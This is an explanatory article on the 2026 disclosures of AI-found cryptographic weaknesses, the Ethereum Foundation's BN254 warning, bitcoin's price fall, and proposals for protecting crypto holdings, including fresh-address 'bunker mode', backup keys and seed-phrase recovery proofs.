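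The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no "immediate threat to the public" but did not explain why. One possible reason is that an attack would cost too much to run. Another is that an attack is affordable but known only to people who will not use it. In that case, the public is safe only until somebody else has the same idea, and the companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two laboratories had separately found weaknesses within a few months, though they did not say whether these were the same ones.

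The companies' actions are more informative than their descriptions of the danger. Both had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Such a migration is expensive, and rushing it can cause outages, so they probably took the problem seriously. However, they did not switch anything off that weekend. The schedule fits a danger that they expect to grow over months, but it also fits general caution about what the next models might find, so it is not evidence of how strong the existing attacks are.

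According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, the Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the 2,048-bit version of RSA common in online finance. This is consistent with Prince's advice, because a method can have a weakness even if nobody can break it at the key sizes in use. The report offers little reassurance to holders of bitcoin or ether, because neither network uses RSA to authorise payments. Their signatures rely on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, which is a different problem from factoring.

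### The Ethereum Foundation's warning about BN254

The only warning to name a system appeared on the Ethereum Foundation's blog on Sunday 6 December. Drake and Antonio Sanso, a researcher at the Foundation, wrote that "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers," as quoted in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026).

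BN254 is an elliptic curve like secp256k1, but applications use it to check zero-knowledge proofs, such as the one Babbush and colleagues published for their secret circuits. Tornado Cash uses these proofs to hide the link between the sender and the receiver of a payment. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret called a deposit note. The pool's contract is a program on the blockchain that holds the money and releases it under fixed rules. Later, the user gives the contract a proof that they know the secret for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. If the proof passes, the contract pays the sum to a new address.

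The contract relies on the proof alone to check that someone has deposited money, so anyone who could forge a proof could withdraw other people's deposits. Drake said that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash and that attacks were within reach of well-resourced adversaries. He and Sanso also named the privacy services RAILGUN and Privacy Pools, along with bridges, which move assets between blockchains, and rollups, which process transactions in bulk elsewhere and post a proof to the main chain.

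They wrote that ether and tokens in ordinary wallets needed no action, and neither did Ethereum's base layer. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) likewise reported that the Foundation considered the blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. To move money out of an ordinary account, a thief needs an ECDSA signature on secp256k1, and the ability to forge BN254 proofs does not provide one.

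CoinLab does not report the technical grounds for the warning, or any link between it and the laboratories' findings. Confidence in BN254 had long been declining, however. The proofs need an operation called a pairing, which connects the curve to a second number system, and discrete logarithms must be hard to compute both on the curve and in that system. Advances published in 2016 on number systems of this kind led cryptographers to lower their estimate of the work needed to break BN254 from about 2¹²⁸ steps to roughly 2¹⁰⁰, a factor of around 270 million. The privacy-focused cryptocurrency Zcash changed curves in 2018. The 2016 advances did not change the estimate for secp256k1, which has no pairing that can be used in practice. This history does not explain why Drake and Sanso decided that BN254 was insecure "now".

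At the time of the warning, Tornado Cash's four pools held about 306,000 ether, worth about $444 million, and RAILGUN held about $100 million. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so its users can protect themselves only by withdrawing. Users of some of the other applications can vote to upgrade them. Drake and Sanso advised people to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks, send each deposit to a fresh address, and beware of fake recovery services, since anyone who obtains a deposit note can take the deposit. Users withdrew about 5,150 ether, less than 2% of the total, in the first three hours. CoinLab reported no attack.

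### The fall in bitcoin's price

Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December, the day before the US statements. By the afternoon of Saturday 5 December it was near $43,200, a fall of about 27% in four days, according to The Rupture Brief. Prices had already been falling in November, so the disclosures cannot explain the whole decline since the autumn, and they may not explain all of that week's fall.

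Trading on the Saturday shows more clearly how closely the market was following the news. Within three minutes of the laboratories' joint statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, presumably because traders saw the words "no immediate threat". It had lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon, perhaps because people had by then read the rest and found nothing about elliptic curves. Soon after the Foundation's warning the next day, CoinLab listed bitcoin at about $46,700, up 8.4% in 24 hours, and ether up by more than 10%. Traders apparently did not see the problem with BN254 as a threat to ordinary coins.

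None of these movements is evidence about the mathematics. Traders had the same public statements as everyone else, and a holder who thinks a break is unlikely may still sell before more nervous holders do.

### How far the disclosures support Drake

Drake's October claim was about ECDSA. The December findings would confirm his worst case only if they showed that ordinary computers could recover a secp256k1 key in about a week.

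As of 7 December 2026, neither the US agencies nor Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly whether secp256k1 was affected. The nearest thing to reassurance was the Foundation's advice that ordinary wallets need no action, but it addressed only whether the problem with BN254 spreads to them. Drake, who co-wrote the advice, had spent the autumn worrying about those same wallets for other reasons.

The laboratories probably would not have cleared secp256k1 even if they could, because each algorithm they cleared would narrow an attacker's search. Their silence about any single curve is therefore almost no evidence of whether that curve is safe, as with the gap in OpenAI's October release.

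There is also little public information about the kind of computer an attacker would need. The laboratories did not specify one. The US agencies described the discoveries as a concern "alongside" quantum computing, which suggests a separate danger but does not establish that ordinary computers are enough. Only the Foundation explicitly warned about classical attackers, and its warning concerns BN254. Nobody has published figures for how fast an attack based on any of the secret findings would be. Cryptographers use the word "weakness" for any attack that takes less work than expected, even if it would still take too much computation to carry out.

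The December disclosures supply evidence that Drake's argument lacked in October. He then had to reason from AI's success with famous mathematical problems to its possible success against cryptography, and Lindell could fairly reply that proving hard theorems is a different skill from breaking a deployed system. Two laboratories have since reported that their models found mathematical weaknesses in deployed systems, and the British agency has called the discovery valid. Lindell's reply still holds for ECDSA, since the disclosures include no evidence of a weakness in ECDSA, but it is no longer a general reason to doubt that AI can do this kind of research.

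The BN254 warning fits Drake's view that extra algebraic structure adds risk, and it shows that researchers at the Foundation now consider this widely used elliptic curve unsafe against ordinary computers. But Drake was one of the warning's two authors, so it is not an independent check on his judgement. BN254 was also already known to be weaker than secp256k1, for reasons that do not apply to secp256k1.

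Suppose a reader in October gave a practical classical break of secp256k1 by the end of 2027 a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks December's announcements were three times as likely if such a break is coming as if it is not. The reader's estimate should then rise to odds of 3 to 19, or about 14%. The factor of three is only an assumption, but this reader would need a factor above 19 to conclude that a break is more likely than not. Announcements that name no algorithm are unlikely to be that informative, because the agencies and laboratories could have used nearly the same words about a problem unrelated to secp256k1.

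Drake had been suspicious of OpenAI's October release, which contained no results on elliptic curves. He was right that laboratories would keep sensitive cryptographic findings out of public view, since both companies did so. The companies dated their work only to "recent months", so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI already had such a finding on 6 October, or whether Drake's warning came before or after the discoveries.

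Outsiders may learn even less about the next finding. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography, according to Soghoian. The agency had also proposed requiring anyone who does such research in future to have a security clearance and to show it the results first. Under such rules, a laboratory that found a weakness in secp256k1 would have to tell the NSA before telling the people whose coins depend on the curve.

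## Exposed public keys and the proposal to move coins to unused addresses

A thief who could solve the discrete logarithm problem on secp256k1 would still need to see a coin's public key to steal it. Owners can partly control whether that key is exposed, without waiting for Bitcoin or Ethereum to change its rules. On 7 October 2026, Drake asked the industry to move its funds to fresh addresses, which have never signed a transaction, and called this "bunker mode".

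### When a public key becomes visible

Bitcoin's earliest software wrote a miner's public key directly into the output that paid the miner. Anyone who downloads the ledger can read these keys, even if the owner has never spent the coins. Most of the bitcoin that researchers attribute to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, is still in these outputs.

Most later address types hide the public key behind a hash until the first spend. An attacker who sees only the hash would have to guess keys until one matched it. For the most common types, that would take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, which is more work than solving the discrete logarithm problem. Spending from an address reveals the key, so any coins left there or sent there later lack this protection.

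Taproot, the newest common address type, went back to exposing the public key. In BIP 341, the 2020 proposal that specified Taproot, Pieter Wuille, Jonas Nick and Anthony Towns explained that hashing the key would take extra space on the ledger. They also considered the hash very weak protection, because it lapses while a payment waits for confirmation and because a large share of all bitcoin was exposed anyway. Drake's critics made similar points six years later.

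| Where the coins are | How the address begins | When others can see the public key |
|---|---|---|
| Early Bitcoin output | No address | As soon as coins arrive |
| Bitcoin, original hashed type | 1 | With the first spend |
| Bitcoin, hashed script | 3 | With the first spend |
| Bitcoin, SegWit (2017) | bc1q | With the first spend |
| Bitcoin, Taproot (2021) | bc1p | As soon as coins arrive |
| Ordinary Ethereum account | 0x | With the first transaction |

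Ethereum's rule resembles the one for hashed Bitcoin addresses, but it leaves far more money exposed because Ethereum users tend to use one account for years, both to receive money and to pay. Torpey (2026) pointed this out in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*.

A public key can also leak without any payment on the ledger where the coins are. Some websites ask Ethereum users to log in by signing a message, and whoever receives the signature can compute the public key from it. The same Ethereum address works on dozens of compatible networks, so a payment from it on any of them reveals the key for all of them. Bitcoin has a similar problem because of the 2017 split that created Bitcoin Cash. If someone sold their Bitcoin Cash but never moved the matching bitcoin, the public key for that bitcoin is visible on the Bitcoin Cash chain.

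### Extended public keys

Most wallets store one master secret and compute all their keys from it. A Bitcoin standard, BIP 32, lets a program do the public half of this work without knowing any secrets. It needs an extended public key, which is a public key K together with a 32-byte number c. To get the public key for address number i, the program hashes c, K and i into a number tᵢ and computes

Kᵢ = K + tᵢG

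If k is the private key that matches K, the private key for address i is

kᵢ = k + tᵢ mod n

A program with the extended public key can list every address in that part of the wallet and add up the balances, but it can't spend anything. This is convenient for a phone app paired with a hardware wallet (a small device that keeps the private keys offline), an online shop that gives each customer a new address, or an accountant. Many wallet apps send this key to a company's server, which looks up the balances.

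Anyone who has the extended key also has K. If they could solve the discrete logarithm problem for K, they could use the second formula to compute the private key of every address in that part of the wallet, including addresses that look safe on the ledger because they have never spent a coin.

### The interval before confirmation

Even a coin at a fresh address becomes vulnerable for a while when its owner spends it. *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply*, by the blockchain data firm Glassnode, separates coins exposed "at rest", whose public keys anyone can already look up, from coins exposed "on spend", whose public keys appear only when the owner broadcasts a payment.

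The week-long attack in Drake's definition poses little threat to a payment awaiting confirmation unless the payment gets stuck. Bitcoin Core, the network's main software, keeps an unconfirmed payment in its queue for up to two weeks by default. If the sender offers too low a fee on a busy day, the public key could be visible for more than a week while the coins are still at the old address. The sender can usually fix this by raising the fee.

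### How many bitcoins are exposed

By Glassnode's count for October 2026, 6.26 million bitcoin had visible public keys, or about 31% of all bitcoin in existence. About 4.33 million of these were exposed because their owners had reused an address, and about 1.94 million because of the address format. Exchanges held nearly 1.8 million of the exposed coins, or 57% of their balances.

Glassnode had found 6.04 million exposed coins in May, so about 220,000 more became exposed in the months after Babbush and colleagues urged everyone to start migrating. Nearly all of the increase came from address reuse.

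Some large holders reuse addresses far more than others. In May, Glassnode classed 85% of the bitcoin at the exchange Binance as exposed, along with all of the coins at Bitfinex and Robinhood, compared with 5% at Coinbase and about 2% at Fidelity. The American, British and Salvadoran governments had no exposed coins. Exchanges' wallets are harder to manage than governments' because exchanges pay out to customers all day, but Coinbase has avoided most of the exposure despite being a very large exchange. Across exchanges as a group, the share of coins with hidden public keys fell from about 55% in 2018 to about 45% this year.

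In principle, owners could remove all of the exposure from address reuse by moving their coins to a hashed address that has never spent anything. Owners of Taproot coins can do the same. But some owners have lost their keys and cannot move their coins.

The old outputs are the hardest to deal with. Sergio Demian Lerner, who studied the pattern of early mining, attributed about 22,000 blocks to Satoshi, each with a reward of 50 BTC. The total, about 1.1 million BTC, is more than half of all the bitcoin held in output formats that expose the public key, and the owner has not moved it for well over a decade. Glassnode says such coins may stay exposed indefinitely unless the network agrees to change its rules, which would probably be contentious.

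Glassnode's count also misses any public keys that owners have revealed outside the Bitcoin ledger, such as by sharing an extended public key. The remaining 69% of bitcoin is therefore an upper limit on the share with hidden keys, and the true share is lower by an unknown amount.

### How bunker mode works

Drake's plan has four parts:

1. The largest holders go first. Drake named Binance, Robinhood and Tether, according to Torpey.
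2. They move their assets gradually to fresh addresses, whose public keys nobody else has seen.
3. The coins then stay put as far as possible. Whenever an owner does have to spend from an address, they also move everything else it holds to another fresh address. Ideally both happen in the same block, as Wise reported.
4. This continues until the networks have what Drake calls post-AI cryptography, meaning signatures that neither a quantum computer nor AI-driven mathematics is expected to break.

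Most of this was already familiar to Bitcoin users. In 2008, Satoshi recommended using a new key pair for every transaction to protect privacy. Juan Galt, a pseudonymous reporter for Bitcoin Magazine, wrote that "only an Ethereum developer would think that not reusing addresses is 'Bunker mode'". Galt was right that the advice is old, but many people have not followed it, leaving 4.33 million BTC at reused addresses.

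Starting with the largest holders makes sense if breaking a key takes a week. A thief with one computing cluster could then break about 52 keys a year and would choose those that control the most money. An exchange that keeps 100,000 BTC at one reused address would be among the first targets.

Drake also thanked Satoshi, whose large exposed holdings he thought would shield smaller investors from the first attacks. Those holdings would do little to protect an exchange, because each of Satoshi's keys controls only about 50 BTC and a thief would have no reason to take those first. They would protect somebody with 10 BTC, since a single cluster breaking one key a week would need more than 400 years to get through Satoshi's 22,000 keys. A faster attack, or many thieves at once, would shorten that time.

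On 3 December, the day after the US government's announcements, Drake gave more specific advice. Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the crypto outlet Unchained, says he urged Binance to empty two exposed Bitcoin addresses "ASAP". He gave other custodians, the companies that hold coins for customers, 8 to 12 weeks, and said holders with less than $10 million did not need to act. The cryptographer Jonas Nick, one of Taproot's designers, called the evidence that curves of this size were broken "very thin".

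### What Binance did

Binance announced on 5 December that it was moving the coins in its cold (offline) wallets to new addresses in batches. By the next day it had moved about 340,525 BTC, worth close to $15 billion, to eight new SegWit addresses, according to a Galaxy Research count in The Rupture Brief's *Binance Moves About $15 Billion in Bitcoin Into Addresses* (2026). That equals nearly a fifth of the exposed coins that Glassnode found on exchanges in October.

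The exchange described the change as "standard address management practice across the industry". Given Glassnode's figure of 85% in May, it had evidently not been following that practice itself. Binance also wrote that there was no public evidence that a quantum computer could break Bitcoin's signatures, and that customers did not need to do anything. Customers could have done little except withdraw, because they have a claim on Binance's coins but hold none of the keys. Their protection therefore depends on which addresses the company uses.

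Galaxy put all exposed bitcoin at just under 7 million after the move, down 3.7% in a week. Its total is higher than Glassnode's, presumably because the two firms classify addresses differently. The drop is at most about 270,000 BTC, which is less than Binance moved, so either some of Binance's coins already had hidden keys or other people exposed about 70,000 BTC or more in the same week.

The eight new addresses hold an average of about 42,600 BTC each, worth nearly $2 billion. When Binance first pays out from one of them, it will reveal that address's public key, and it will have to move the remaining coins immediately to keep them protected by a hidden key. Using several hundred smaller addresses would put less money at risk with each payment, but Binance would have more keys to manage.

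### A holder with 10 BTC

Suppose Carol, a freelancer, has 10 BTC at a single address, A. Clients sent it in twenty payments. She has spent from A before, so her public key is on the ledger.

Carol first sets up a new account on her hardware wallet and does not share its extended public key with any company. The wallet gives her a fresh address, B. A careful owner would normally first test a new address by sending a small amount there and spending it, but spending from B would reveal its public key. Carol instead restores her backup phrase on a second device and checks that it also produces B.

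She then sends 0.01 BTC from A to B as a test and, once it arrives, sends the other 9.99 BTC. A's public key was already exposed, so the two payments reveal nothing new. Basis Desk listed a fast Bitcoin fee of 6 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per unit of transaction size on 3 December. At that rate, a transaction that combines all twenty of Carol's payments would cost less than $5. Address A is now empty, so anybody who worked out its private key would get nothing. Carol still has to give her clients new addresses, because any coins they still send to A will be exposed on arrival.

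A month later, Carol owes a builder 1 BTC. Address B holds two separate outputs, the 0.01 BTC from her test and the other 9.99 BTC. By default, her wallet might spend only the larger output, paying the builder and sending the change to a new address, C. That would reveal B's public key while leaving 0.01 BTC there. Carol therefore selects both outputs by hand, so that 1 BTC goes to the builder and the other 9 BTC, minus the fee, goes to C.

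While that payment waits for confirmation, the public key for all 10 BTC is visible. Carol could have reduced this risk by first splitting her coins across ten fresh addresses, with 1 BTC at each. She would then have revealed only one public key, or two if the fee had to come from another address, and the public keys for the rest of her coins would have stayed hidden.

On Ethereum the same procedure takes more work. An ordinary account usually pays one recipient per transaction, so the payment and the sweep are separate transactions, which is presumably why Drake wants them in the same block. The owner generally has to transfer each kind of token separately and must keep enough ether to pay the fees. The owner also has to withdraw any coins locked in an application before moving them.

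By Drake's own standard, Carol does not need to do any of this yet. His December advice begins at $10 million, and her coins were worth about $480,000 on 7 December, when Bitcoin traded near $48,000.

### Losses from moving

Buterin told people not to scramble because moving funds causes losses of its own. People copy an address wrongly, lose the backup for a new wallet, or fall for a thief who offers to help. According to *Binance Pledges $10 Million to Shield Crypto From Quantum Threats* (Faisal, 2026), Binance warned that scammers might use its transfers as a pretext to contact customers, and stressed that it never asks for a private key or recovery phrase.

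Drake did not dispute this. He had asked the industry to begin "calmly" and, Torpey reported, added that a rushed migration would do more harm than good. He and Buterin differ mainly over how soon large holders should start.

The answer depends on the size of the holding, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, before replacement signatures are ready, somebody starts breaking one key a week, and a 2% chance that a thief would then get to an address as small as Carol's in time. Her risk from staying put is 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 500. If one in every 200 amateur migrations goes wrong, moving is more dangerous for her than waiting. An exchange with 100,000 BTC behind one key would be among the first targets, so its risk is close to 10%, and it has professional staff to make the transfer. The exchange should move first even if these inputs are wrong by a factor of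 several.

Small holders can leave their existing coins where they are and use a new address each time they receive more, with almost no downside.

### Shared extended keys

Zach Herbert, a co-founder of the hardware-wallet maker Foundation Devices, objected that the plan fails if extended public keys have been shared. If Carol's wallet app had sent her extended key to a server, moving her coins to the next address in the same account would not hide her public keys from anyone who controls or breaches that server, and they could open the entire account by working out one private key.

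This is a serious gap for ordinary users, many of whom don't know that their app shares such a key. But it is narrower than exposure on the ledger, which anyone can read, because a thief would need access to the server's records as well as the break.

Owners can also fix this problem. Wallets normally create accounts with a different formula, which requires the master secret, so solving the key for an old account does not reveal the keys for a new one. That is why Carol began with a new account. She then needs a way to check her balance without sharing the new extended key. The most private way is to run her own Bitcoin node, which few people with small holdings do. Exchanges and other custodians generally run their own systems, so Herbert's objection matters least for the holders Drake wanted to move first.

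### Coins that nobody can safely spend

Eli Ben-Sasson, a co-founder of the Ethereum scaling company StarkWare, pointed out that people could not safely spend their coins again without new wallets. How much this matters depends on how quickly an attacker can break a key. If it takes a week, Carol can go on paying builders for years, provided she moves the remainder to an unused address each time. If it takes a minute, an attacker could steal her coins before a payment is confirmed, so they are safe only while she leaves them unspent.

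Drake acknowledged from the start that "exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography", as he wrote in the post that Wise covered. Binance likewise told its customers that full protection depends on the networks adopting post-quantum signatures. By 3 December, according to Basis Desk, Drake expected wallets to have production-ready tools for hash-based signatures within months. However, wallets can use these signatures on Bitcoin only once the network's rules accept them.

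Ben-Sasson also objected that other parts of Ethereum would fail. Its validators' signatures and the data commitments that rollups depend on also use elliptic curves, and users can't fix either by changing address. Many tokens, including digital dollars such as Tether's, are entries in a contract, and a few keys control who can issue more. If those keys have signed transactions before, a thief who broke them could create new tokens at will, and moving to a fresh address would not protect holders.

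Bunker mode therefore protects bitcoin much more completely than ether or tokens. A Bitcoin holder needs the network to keep checking signatures and adding blocks, and mining relies on hash functions. An Ethereum holder also needs the validators to survive and, for many assets, the contracts as well.

### What surviving coins would be worth

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, and the security researcher Taylor Monahan questioned the point of moving coins to unused addresses. If somebody breaks ECDSA and starts emptying famous addresses, the coins that aren't stolen may become worthless. The price fell by about 27% in four days in December, when no thefts of this kind had been reported, so a sharp fall after real thefts seems very likely.

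For a single holder, this is a weak reason not to move the coins. Carol's decision has almost no effect on the price, and if bitcoin lost 90% of its value, she would still rather have 10 BTC than none. Someone who expects the price to go to zero has reason to sell, but still benefits from keeping the coins safe until the sale.

The objection is stronger against bunker mode as a plan for the whole industry. Large holders can influence the price by moving their exposed coins, because thieves cannot steal and sell the coins they hide. If all the exchanges did what Binance did, they would put nearly 1.8 million BTC out of thieves' reach. But Satoshi's 1.1 million BTC would still be within reach, along with the coins of everyone else who has died or lost their keys. If thieves took even a small part of those, buyers would see that Bitcoin's signatures no longer prove ownership.

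Torpey reported Lindell's point that a general break of public-key cryptography would let criminals impersonate bank websites and distribute malware as genuine apps or operating systems, though Lindell saw no evidence that anyone could do this. Such malware could also steal the private key directly from a phone or laptop, in which case hiding the public key would not protect the coins.

Moving coins can protect an owner against slow theft while the network functions, but it cannot keep the network functioning. Qureshi instead suggested that owners prepare backup keys.

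## Backup keys and recovery after a break

Qureshi proposed his backup-key plan, Cryptographic Recovery Mode, in October 2026. The owner of an address registers a second key in advance, whose security depends only on a hash function. If the old signatures fail, the network's validators accept the second key. In an essay that appeared in Chinese on 29 November, *Dragonfly：AI 或加速密码学风险，区块链需要提前设计恢复模式* (2026), he argues that AI may speed up the risks to cryptography, so blockchains need to design a recovery mode in advance.

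The plan responds to a basic limit of blockchains, which Jump Crypto (2026), the crypto arm of a trading firm, described in a post about Solana: "a valid signature is the only proof of authority". A bank can ask for a passport when somebody steals a customer's password, but nodes have no other way to tell the owner from a thief who has computed the private key d. The network could freeze the account, but that would lock out the owner too. To let the owner back in, it needs a test that someone who knows only d would fail. The owner could use a different key recorded before the break, or prove knowledge of an older secret from which the wallet computed d.

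### Registering a backup key

Suppose Dave has an ordinary Ethereum account and Ethereum adopts a scheme of Qureshi's type. One simple version would work like this:

1. **Registration.** Dave's wallet creates a hash-based key pair and computes a hash, H, of the new public key. Using his ordinary ECDSA key, Dave signs a transaction that records H as the backup for his address. He stores the backup private key offline and carries on as before.
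2. **Activation.** After a break, validators switch to rules that reject ECDSA signatures from ordinary accounts. Old keys can no longer move money, whoever holds them.
3. **Recovery.** Dave publishes the backup public key, along with a signature from the backup private key that transfers his account to a new permanent key. Nodes check that the public key hashes to H and that the signature is valid.

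A thief who knows d gets stuck at the third step, because d is no help in forging a hash-based signature.

Dave has to register his backup key before the break because he authorises the registration with ECDSA. Afterwards, a thief could sign an equally valid registration for Dave's address, and nodes could not tell which was his. For the same reason, the rules must not let the old key replace a backup that Dave has already registered, and only the backup key should be able to do so.

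A thief with a secret method could also exploit the registry before stealing anything. They could register their own backup keys for accounts whose owners had not done so, then wait to claim those accounts as the owner in recovery mode. A deadline announced after the first thefts would come too late to prevent this. Closing the registry early would reduce the danger but also shut out honest owners who are slow to act.

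Registration can also conflict with bunker mode, since signing the registration reveals a public key that the owner may have been keeping hidden. To avoid this, Bitcoin developers have discussed having the owner sign a statement naming the new key but publish only a timestamped hash of it. If a break comes, the owner reveals the statement, and the timestamp shows that it existed before the deadline. The public key stays hidden until then, but an owner who loses the statement can't use this recovery method.

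The backup could instead be part of the address from the start. *Algorithm Agility for Bitcoin*, a proposal on Bitcoin's developer mailing list, would have holders lock coins to two signature schemes, an inexpensive one for daily use and the hash-based SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA costs more, and owners would use it only to move to a new scheme if the first one failed. Someone who left a wallet's master secret untouched for 75 years could still recover the coins, but only if they had already moved them to the new type of output.

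### Solana's version

Solana, a faster rival to Ethereum, also plans to support backup keys. Its developers announced on 3 December that they aim to open registration on the main network by 31 March 2027, according to Basis Desk's *Solana Sets Post-Quantum Roadmap for March 2027* (2026). Users will be able to register keys under three post-quantum schemes, two based on lattices and one on hash functions. If one scheme fails, the network will reject its signatures and fall back on another key the user has registered. This protects users if a post-quantum scheme proves weak, as well as if elliptic-curve cryptography is broken.

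The hash-based option is the closest to Qureshi's idea, but its signatures do not yet fit in a Solana transaction. One SLH-DSA-128s signature takes 7,856 bytes, and a transaction can hold at most 4,096. A signature from ML-DSA-44, one of the lattice schemes, takes 2,420 bytes. In principle, people could still register hash-based keys now, because the public key is only 32 bytes, and the developers could raise the transaction size limit before anybody has to sign with one.

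The March date may be too late for the worst case. By 4 December, Qureshi thought networks might have to stop using elliptic curves within months, though he did not consider the threat immediate, according to EconoTimes' *Dragonfly Managing Partner Says ECC Migration Timeline Could Be Months, Not Years*.

### Proving knowledge of a seed phrase

Many owners already have a secret that a thief could not compute, even though they have registered nothing. Most modern wallets start from a seed phrase, 12 or 24 words the owner writes down as a backup. The wallet hashes the phrase repeatedly to produce a master secret, hashes that to produce account keys, and derives each address's private key d from those. A thief who has computed d would have to reverse the hash functions to recover the phrase.

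Buterin (2024), in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency*, built a rescue plan for Ethereum on this fact. After a sudden break, developers would release a hard fork that did four things:

- undo every block since large-scale theft clearly began;
- disable ordinary transactions from accounts that rely on ECDSA;
- allow transactions from accounts that set their own rules for what counts as a valid signature, if Ethereum did not allow them already;
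- let owners claim their accounts with a zero-knowledge proof.

The owner of address A proves that they know a secret x for which

last 20 bytes of keccak(pub(h(x))) = A

Here h is a function from an approved list that turns a secret into a private key, pub computes the public key from the private key, and keccak is Ethereum's hash function. A thief knows the output of h but needs an input that produces it, which is as hard to guess as the key behind a hashed address.

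The owner cannot publish x, because a thief watching the queue would copy it and submit a competing claim. The proof hides x and is tied to the new signing rules the owner has chosen for the account, so anyone who copies it can only repeat the owner's request. Buterin would use a type of proof called a STARK, which relies on hash functions and would therefore remain secure if elliptic curves were broken. STARKs are large, so he suggested combining many owners' proofs into one.

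The choice of x matters if the owner has shared an extended public key. A thief who has that key and has found kᵢ, the private key for one address, can subtract tᵢ from kᵢ to get k, the private key one level up. A proof of knowing k would not exclude that thief, so the proof has to start from a secret above k that the wallet hashed in a step that needs private information.

Or Sattath and Shai Wyborski had published a similar scheme in 2023. In a reply to Buterin, Wyborski explained that theirs lets owners pay the fee from the threatened account, which helps if they have no other ether. The drawback is that the proofs can't be combined. To save space, Sattath and Wyborski also designed a version in which the owner posts the proof only if someone attempts fraud.

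Bitcoin developers are considering the same approach. *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* would eventually stop people from spending with the old signatures, and its optional last phase would let owners recover coins with a zero-knowledge proof of their seed phrase. Ray, Gautam and Ryan (2026), of the crypto bank Anchorage Digital, designed a procedure that checks such a proof and moves a frozen account to a post-quantum key in one step. The wallet can compute the new key from the existing seed phrase, so the owner doesn't need a new backup. In August, Brink (2026), a non-profit that funds Bitcoin developers, included a group of rescue protocols in its map of Bitcoin's post-quantum projects.

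Owners can also recover bitcoin at a hashed address without a seed phrase if they have never revealed the public key, because the key itself can serve as the secret. The owner first publishes a hash that commits to both the public key and a new destination. Once the hash is safely in the ledger, the owner reveals the key and completes the transfer. A thief who sees the key at that point has no earlier commitment to match it.

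A Taproot address displays a public key, but the internal key behind it can stay secret. A typical wallet computes the displayed key P′ from the internal key P as P′ = P + H(P)G, where H is a hash function and G is a fixed point on the curve. After a break, a thief could find the private key for P′ but would have to guess P, unless the owner had shared an extended public key that reveals it.

### Which owners each method leaves out

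| Holder | Registered backup key | Seed-phrase proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange that holds its key as shares on several machines | Works if it registers in time | Usually fails |
| Person with a seed phrase who never hears of the problem | Fails | Works |
| Ethereum user with a random key and no phrase | Works if they register in time | Fails |
| Bitcoin miner from 2009 who still has the keys | Works if they register in time | Fails |
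| Owner who has lost every key and phrase | Fails | Fails |

Seed-phrase proofs don't work for keys generated directly at random, because those keys aren't derived from an earlier secret. Bitcoin's main software made keys this way until 2016, so the proofs would not help Satoshi. Many custodians generate a key in pieces so that no single machine ever holds it, which usually means the whole key has no seed phrase. As of 3 December, Solana's developers had a proof for accounts made from seed phrases but had not detailed how to recover keys that users imported without a seed phrase.

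The two methods therefore complement each other. Exchanges have staff who can register backup keys within weeks. Someone who keeps a seed phrase in a drawer may not learn of the break for years, but a seed-phrase proof would still work if the network had kept the account frozen. Registration alone would not protect the people least likely to follow the news.

### Deciding that a break has happened

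Buterin's plan begins with an announcement that thieves already have quantum computers, but the first thefts might be hard to recognise. A participant in the discussion, domothy, pointed out that if somebody emptied a large exchange wallet, everyone would assume it was an ordinary hack. A thief could also take modest sums from unrelated accounts for months.

Drake (2018), in *Cryptographic canaries and backups*, suggested an automatic alarm. Ethereum would offer a bounty to anyone who proved that a type of cryptography was failing. The bounty would be perhaps 50,000 ether, worth about $73 million at the price on 6 December 2026. The proof could be a signature for a public key made from a publicly known phrase, so that nobody had ever held the private key. Claiming the bounty would immediately shut down the weak system and start a safer one. Drake wanted the test to be easier than breaking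 a real key, so that it would be broken first.

At a billion billion operations a second, the best known general attack would need about 2,500 years to break a test key on a 192-bit curve. Suppose someone finds a method that breaks secp256k1 in a week on the same machine. If its running time scales as a fixed power of the curve's size, it would break the test key in less than a second. Attacks too weak to break secp256k1 could therefore break the test key, but one new idea could also make both keys breakable on the same day. The test key would then give no warning unless the first person with the method chose to claim the bounty.

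One reader objected in 2018 that a thief could make more by draining accounts quietly than by claiming the bounty. Drake replied that companies would want the publicity and a rare chance to earn a large sum legally. That reply is weaker after December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and withheld the methods, because a responsible laboratory that could claim such a bounty might decide not to.

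A false alarm would also lock out every owner who had no way to recover in recovery mode. That is a practical reason to have seed-phrase proofs ready before choosing a trigger. If most owners can regain access within a day, the network can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

### Payments that thieves have already made

A backup key protects only what is still in the account when recovery mode begins. Getting back money already stolen means rewriting the ledger, as Buterin proposed. Ethereum adds about 7,200 blocks a day, so if developers needed two weeks to agree on a fork and release it, they would have to undo about 100,000 blocks, plus those added before anyone noticed the thefts. This would also erase every honest payment in those blocks, so someone who had sold a car for ether would lose the ether after handing over the car.

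Ethereum has reversed a theft before. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, and a hard fork the following month made the ether available to the original investors. The fund's rules had kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, so the fork did not have to undo any blocks. Opponents of the fork kept the old chain running, which survives as Ethereum Classic. After a break of ECDSA, thieves could sell stolen coins within minutes, often to innocent buyers.

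Recovery software written and tested beforehand would reduce the number of blocks in dispute. Networks could also decide in advance not to reverse earlier thefts, which would be harsh on the first victims but would spare everyone else a rollback.
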